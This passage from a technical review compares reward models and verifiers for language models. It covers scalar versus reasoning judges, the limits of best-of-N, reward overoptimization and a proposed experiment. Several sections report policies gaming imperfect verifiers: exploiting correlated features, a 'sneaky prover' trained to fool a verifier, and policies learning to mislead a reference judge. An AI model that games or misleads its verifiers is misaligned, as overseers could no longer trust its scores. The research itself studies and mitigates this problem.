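If the third prediction holds, better data should not close the gap on tasks that need more serial work than a single forward pass can do. The strongest scalar models provide a partial test of this.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained the Skywork-Reward-V2 models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs. People checked some of the pairs using search engines and code execution, and language models used these checked pairs as examples when labelling more. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs from an early version of the data beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement. An experimental version of the final model was also trained on 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

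*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) changed the labels to record whether a response satisfies a given principle, such as "accuracy of information". Its models take the principle and the response as input and predict that label. The scalar version outputs "Yes" or "No" in one pass, and the reasoning version writes an analysis first.

JudgeBench groups its pairs by subject, so its results show where each approach helps. The second row shows a scalar model, trained on ordinary preference labels for similar data, that Wang, Zeng and colleagues used as a baseline.

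| Model | Reasons | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | No | 76.6% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 78.6% |
| Preference labels, 70B | No | 63.0% | 69.4% | 82.1% | 71.4% |
| Principles, 70B | No | 74.0% | 74.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, with reversed pairs | No | 79.9% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 85.7% |
| Principles, 32B | Yes | 74.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 90.5% |
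| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% |

The best scalar model beats both reasoning models on knowledge and, by a small margin, on maths. Knowledge questions mostly require recall, and the maths responses usually include their working, so judging either takes few sequential steps that aren't already written out. Reasoning models still do better on logic puzzles and programs. A program doesn't show what happens when it runs, and a short solution to a puzzle may leave out many of the deductions.

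This is the best evidence that limited expressivity holds back the strong scalar models, but it is far from conclusive. The coding part has only 42 pairs, and o3-mini leads the best scalar model by six. The scalar model's coding and reasoning scores also rose with the extra data, so they may not have reached a limit.

The models differ in more than depth, and JudgeBench's scoring rule also puts judges that compare two responses at a disadvantage. It counts them as right only if they prefer the better response in both orders. One reasoning judge scored 77.1% when the better response came first, 65.1% when it came second, and 62.6% when it had to be right both times. Scalar models score each response separately, so the order cannot change which one they prefer. The reasoning model trained on principles also scores responses separately, so comparing it with the scalar version is fairer, although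 the two started from different base models.

Training alone can produce large gaps. The scalar model trained on preferences scored 68.9% overall on JudgeBench, and the one trained on principles scored 76.3%. Most of that gain depended on telling the model which principle to apply in each subject, since its score fell to 70.9% when it was always told to judge by accuracy. Reasoning raised the overall score by another 5.1 points, to 81.4%.

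The base model also matters. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, Skywork's model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored nearly seven points higher on JudgeBench than the one built on Qwen3-8B, even though the Qwen model has more layers (36 against 32).

Scalar models can be clearly better at judging qualities other than correctness. PrincipleBench tests whether a reward model can judge a named quality, such as clarity or the absence of repetition. The scalar model trained on principles scored 91.6%, and the reasoning version scored 83.8%. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason about maths and code give too much weight to correctness. Judging many of these qualities also takes little serial work, so a single pass loses nothing by skipping the analysis.

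### Combining weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, which combines 33 imperfect verifiers, some of them reward models and others language models prompted as judges. Weaver turns each score into a yes-or-no vote and estimates each verifier's reliability from the pattern of agreement among them.

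The estimate assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent among correct responses and among incorrect ones. If two verifiers each judge 80% of correct responses and 80% of incorrect ones accurately, they should agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy from such agreement rates and gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers. It needs labels for only a few questions, mainly to estimate how often responses are correct and to set the cut-offs.

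The verifiers chose among 100 solutions by Llama-3.3-70B, a model without special training in reasoning. The table gives averages over MATH-500, GPQA and two sets of MMLU questions.

| Method | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, first solution | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Best reward model on RewardBench | 72.7% |
| Plain average of the top ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
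| o3-mini, first solution | 86.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

Weaver's result depends partly on setting its cut-offs well. In a separate test, it averaged 79.0% with a default cut-off of 0.5, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the data and 87.5% with labels for 5%. The researchers also report that Weaver has trouble on AIMO 2024, a hard competition set where very few solutions are correct.

They then trained a single-pass model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. It kept at least 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by at least 97%. If Weaver's advantage had come from long serial computations, such a small model should have struggled to reproduce it. But they trained it separately for each task, on 80% of the data, so its success doesn't show that it could judge unfamiliar problems.

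These tasks need little serial work beyond the steps written in the solutions, since most of the questions are multiple-choice and many depend on knowledge. Weighting and summing 33 votes adds only constant depth. Weaver therefore shows how much accuracy single-pass verifiers can gain without more serial work, but not whether they can check work that a response leaves out.

### How the predictions hold up

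The pattern across subjects fits the first prediction. Reasoning helps most with maths, code and puzzles, and least with knowledge and safety. But the models also practised written reasoning more in some subjects than in others, and none of these comparisons measures how much serial work a response leaves out.

The Heimdall study cut off the solver's reasoning at various lengths, from none to 16,000 tokens. The single-pass verifier never saw this reasoning, so the longer it was, the more of the solver's work was hidden from the verifier. As the reasoning grew longer, best-of-N fell behind the majority vote. That fits the prediction, but longer reasoning also made the solver more accurate, which helps a vote and may leave the verifier with subtler errors to find.

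The second prediction is less well supported. In maths, reasoning verifiers often have a clear advantage even when solutions show their steps, so something other than expressivity must contribute. Montgomery and colleagues also trained a verifier that read both the solver's full reasoning and the final solution, and its accuracy fell with every selection method.

This result does not contradict the theorem about complete traces. A model's raw reasoning contains false starts, abandoned ideas and corrections, so a correct solution may follow many wrong lines. A single-pass verifier would have to work out which lines the final answer depends on, which is harder than checking that each line follows from the one before. The result shows that giving the verifier more of the solver's text does not necessarily give it a checkable trace.

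Better training has largely closed the gap for maths with written steps, as the Skywork models show. This fits the theory, since one pass can do the check and the model only has to learn it. Insufficient training is therefore the likelier cause of most of the gap on ordinary worked solutions.

The evidence on the third prediction is mixed. *Reasoning Is Not Free* finds that choosing the better of the two modes for each pair helps less as the model grows, because larger models already judge well without reasoning. *Multi-Crit* (2025) similarly reports that, among models that judge text and images, reasoning helps small models more than large ones. But the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models have the same number of layers, so depth cannot explain any narrowing between those two.

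*Think Twice* (2025) finds nearly the opposite for separately trained reward models. Small reasoning models perform worse than even weak scalar models, and reasoning models outperform scalar ones only above 14 billion parameters. A small model may reason too poorly for its analysis to help unless it was trained well. None of these studies varied model size while holding fixed the serial work a model does without showing it, so a gap that shrinks on an average benchmark could still persist on the hardest checks.

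### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive test would fix the model, the data and the compute, and vary only the serial depth of the work that the response leaves out. Composing even permutations of five objects is a suitable task. Each question would be a random sequence of 512 of these permutations, and the response would give the running result after every g-th one. Filler would replace the missing lines to keep all inputs the same length.

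When g is 1, the verifier has 512 separate steps, which it can check in parallel. When g is 512, it has to combine all the letters to check one final result. The total number of permutations to combine stays about the same, but the longest sequence the verifier must combine without seeing intermediate results grows from 1 to 512. In each incorrect response, one line would be wrong and every later line would follow correctly from it, so a verifier could not find the error by looking for many bad steps.

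Researchers would train three verifiers from the same starting weights and with the same examples:

- a scalar model that reads filler tokens after the response
- a reasoning verifier that writes one analysis with the same number of tokens
- a verifier that splits those tokens among many short, independent analyses and averages their verdicts.

All three process the same number of tokens through the same layers, so their compute is nearly equal. During training, all three would have to predict the running result at every letter, so the scalar model would get the same intermediate labels as the reasoning verifier. Running the experiment from both random and pretrained weights would show how much the results depend on skills from pretraining.

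The experiment also needs a control task that looks the same but requires little serial work. The verifiers could add numbers from 0 to 59 and keep the remainder after division by 60, instead of combining permutations. This task also has 60 possible letters and 60 possible results, but a single pass can add any number of letters in parallel. The researchers would first have to confirm that the scalar model can learn this task, since training sometimes fails to find a shallow solution.

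If expressivity is the cause, the scalar model's accuracy should fall towards 50% on permutations as g increases but stay high on addition. Adding layers should raise the value of g at which the model fails much more than adding width, data or filler does. The eight-layer models in He et al. were reliable for only about 110 letters, so models of that depth should fail well before 512.

The rival explanations predict other results. If compute is the cause, filler should close the gap. If the training signal is the cause, intermediate labels should close it at every value of g. If averaging is the cause, the short analyses should do as well as the long one. If skill learned in pretraining is the cause, most of the gap should disappear when all the models start from random weights.

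A version with computer programs would be closer to what reward models judge in practice. Two programs could perform the same operations, but in one program each operation would use the previous result, while in the other the results would be independent. The response would give the final output and the intermediate values after every g-th operation.

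## Training a policy against a verifier that cannot check

A verifier still produces a score when it can't check whether a response is correct. The score then depends on features that tend to accompany correct responses. Selecting or training for high scores therefore favours responses with those features, whether or not they are correct.

The parity shortcut for the five-object problem is a small example. A scorer that compares only parity accepts every correct result and about half of the wrong ones. A policy that guesses randomly among the 120 permutations is right once in 120 attempts on average. Best-of-N with this scorer raises that to at most once in 60, however large N is. Training does no better, because the policy can earn full reward every time by counting the b's and writing any permutation of matching parity. Once it does, all its answers get the same reward, so the score provides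 no signal for learning the rest of the problem.

### How false acceptances cap best-of-N

Suppose a policy answers correctly 2% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 5% of incorrect ones. The system samples N responses and submits one of the accepted ones at random. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance that the submitted response is correct:

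(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Here a is the probability that a response is both correct and accepted, which is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. The probability that the verifier accepts a response, correct or not, is s = 0.018 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067.

| N | At least one response is correct | System submits a correct response | System submits a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 13.4% | 36.6% |
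| 100 | 86.7% | 26.8% | 73.1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 26.9% | 73.1% |

The verifier is 18 times as likely to accept a correct response as an incorrect one, but incorrect responses are 49 times as common. More samples change neither ratio, so the success rate levels off at a/s, about 27%. Accepting every correct response would raise that limit only to 29%. Raising it to 90% would require cutting the verifier's false-acceptance rate from 5% to about 0.2%.

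Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that such a cap holds for any compute budget. When they also assigned a penalty to wrong programs that pass their tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a passing program for a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

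Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote over nine judge calls therefore barely changed results on MATH-500, though it raised GPQA results by as much as 4.8 points.

False-acceptance rates also depend on the policy. On HumanEval, the basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A rate measured before training may therefore be far lower than the trained policy's rate.

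### Rising scores and falling quality

Reward models usually give graded scores, and a system that submits the highest-scoring of N responses can do worse as N grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on its preferences, and then optimised a policy against those. The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell.

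For best-of-N, they fitted the large model's score with

R = d · (α − β·d), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The quantity d² is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of responses from the original one. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The formula, chosen from data up to N = 1,000, also held up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly.

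Random noise in the scores would slow the rise in quality but would not cause a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data, for which a feature such as length no longer indicates quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Rafailov and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model.

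Those experiments measured preference, whereas *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) measured correctness by running programs. Each task had a hidden target program, and a candidate program's true reward was the share of 16 test inputs on which it gave the right output. Two learned verifiers scored candidates from features of their code without running them, while a sound verifier ran them.

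The study defines relative soundness as the true reward of the verifier's choice divided by that of the sound verifier's choice. As N rose to 4,096, relative soundness fell from 0.94 to 0.32 for the shallower learned verifier and to 0.59 for the stronger one. True reward levelled off at about 0.19 with the shallower verifier, while with the stronger one it reached 0.36 and was still rising. With the sound verifier, it rose throughout. In a much smaller programming language, however, true reward under a learned verifier peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, where the sound verifier reached 0.83.

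The learned verifiers were a linear regression and a set of decision trees, not transformers, so these results illustrate the mechanism but not the circuit limit. The researchers also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on short Python tasks, using a fixed and similarly simple reward model. Over 400 steps, the score from the reward model rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The share of tests the programs passed also rose to 0.62, but then fell to 0.06. The researchers report only one run.

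### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

Training can sometimes overcome errors that selection cannot. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response with others to the same question. In the paper's model, the outcome depends on J, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. The policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and deteriorates if J is negative. The size of J affects only how fast the policy improves or deteriorates.

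The verifier in the best-of-N example has J = 0.85. If its errors were random, training could in principle bring the policy close to perfect accuracy, even though selection stalls at 27%. On long words of random even permutations, a single-pass verifier accepts true and false bare answers at almost the same rate, if the conjecture behind that result holds. J is then close to zero, so the reward gives the policy almost no information about the right answer.

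A verifier that relies on correlated features makes systematic errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums of decimal numbers with deliberately flawed verifiers. One verifier accepted the right answer and also wrong answers close to it. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave. Almost all responses then earned the same reward, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with a perfect verifier.

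The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much it damaged the policy. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first, yet the policy ended up worse. Accuracy collapsed when the verifier rewarded a common feature that went with poor reasoning. Wrongly rejecting correct responses mostly delayed learning, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever caused the rejections. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude from 58 studies that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

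### Rewarding steps that a verifier can check

One remedy is to make the policy write out the steps, so that the verifier can check them in parallel instead of working them out itself. Rewarding only right answers does not ensure that the policy writes steps the verifier can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy with that reward on grade-school maths. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people who had 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging them.

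Their alternative is a game between a large policy and a much smaller verifier, which outputs a single number. In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The policy then trains both as a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and as a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. Solutions from both roles go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

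Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to mislead and the helpful prover more accurate. People also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, although its training used no human judgements. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the policy's pretraining compute, but training was unstable with a ten-thousandth. With equal compute, the verifier did not become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

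The method needs problems with known answers and several rounds of training. It also lowers accuracy. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the policy trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. To reduce this tax, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) trains one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in checkable form without changing the answer. The second model still has to do the serial work of supplying any steps the solver left out.

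Subtle errors still get through. In later rounds, the sneaky prover's flaws became more localised and people caught fewer of them, though this was a pilot study with design problems. In one late solution, the prover translated the word problem into the wrong equation. Every later step can follow correctly from such an error, so the verifier also has to compare the solution with the question.

### A verifier that reasons and checks its critiques

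A reasoning verifier can do serial work that the response leaves out, and it can judge proofs that have no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used one as the reward for training a policy to write proofs. The verifier lists the problems it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Initially, the verifier's own reward in training was 1 minus the distance between its score and an expert's.

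This reward left the written critique unchecked, so a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported problems exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, those ratings came from the meta-verifier, so they are not independent evidence that the critiques improved.

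The policy also had to assess its own proofs. The proof's score made up 76% of its reward and the quality of the self-assessment 24%. For a worthless proof, the policy receives 0.24 if its self-assessment accurately explains why the proof deserves 0, and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect.

As the policy improved, experts could no longer label enough of its proofs. Shao and colleagues instead ran many analyses of each proof and used the meta-verifier to check any reported problems. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses gave it, or 1 if no analysis found a genuine problem. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

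For the hardest problems, the search began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses per problem. It could then run up to 16 rounds of revision. Experts judged that the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

Repeated analysis works well against flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis independently misses a flaw 90% of the time, 64 analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, 64 analyses are no better than one.

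Reasoning can also make a verifier a worse training target. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that model-based verifiers for maths are more accurate than fixed rules on static tests but easier for a policy to exploit. Verifiers that classify directly were much harder to exploit than those that generate text. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges on general instructions, with a larger model as the reference judge. On a fixed test set, the two kinds of trained judge agreed with the reference judge almost equally well. But policies trained with non-reasoning judges soon got worse according to the reference judge, while those trained with reasoning judges scored very well by learning to mislead the reference judge too.

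### Proof checkers and code execution

A program can take as many steps as a check requires, so using one as the verifier removes the depth limit. A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs. With no false acceptances, the best-of-N example would reach 84% success at N = 100 and almost 100% at N = 1,000.

The drawback is that the problem and the response must be stated in a form that the program can process. A proof checker can't catch errors in that translation, because it confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

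Running code shows only what a program does on the tested inputs. The original tests for the MBPP tasks accepted 15.3% of the sampled programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection found only about half of these to be wrong. Automatically written tests can also reject correct programs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 62% of the repair tests written by language models were defective in this way.

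Running only some of the responses can be enough to keep a learned reward useful. In the Python experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar, the policy finished with a true reward of 0.06 when the reward model stayed fixed. When they ran 10% of the responses and updated the reward model with the results every 25 steps, it finished at 0.40. Running every response gave 0.46. Updating the reward model with a language model's judgements instead gave 0.29. About two-thirds of the gain from 0.06 to 0.40 therefore came from updating the reward model at all, and the rest from using real test results as labels.

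The number of true checks needed depends on the error. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier in one step out of ten mostly fixed the stalled runs. The collapsing run still collapsed at that rate and needed one every second step.

### A cheap model first, reasoning for hard cases

Staged verification saves compute by running serial checks only on the cases that need them. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a fast reward model to compare pairs of responses when its uncertainty is low, and send the rest to a reasoning judge. This gave better results than sending the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

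A scorer that checks only parity could serve as the first stage for the five-object problem. It can safely reject any answer with the wrong parity and send the rest to the next stage.

In the best-of-N example, the verifier accepts 6.7% of responses. If a reasoning verifier uses 100 times as much compute per response and runs only on those, the average compute per response equals 7.7 single passes instead of 100. Suppose the reasoning verifier also accepts 90% of correct and 5% of incorrect responses, and its errors are independent of the first verifier's. The share of correct responses among those that pass both stages rises from 27% to 87%. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first verifier, the share stays at 27%.

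If the first stage passes on only the cases it marks as uncertain, its confident mistakes never reach the second stage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) stresses that a judge that uses little compute has to flag the cases where it needs help, and that language models' reports of their own uncertainty are unreliable. Training an outcome classifier with cross-entropy encourages calibrated probabilities, but only for responses like those in its training data.

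Optimising the policy makes the first-stage verifier less well calibrated and reduces the compute it saves. As more responses acquire the features this verifier rewards, it may become confident about wrong ones and stop sending them to the reasoning verifier. If the reasoning verifier instead checks everything the first-stage verifier accepts, its workload grows until it is judging nearly every response. Developers who continue to send it only the uncertain cases can add a random sample of the confident ones, to measure how often the first-stage verifier is wrong and retrain it as the policy changes.
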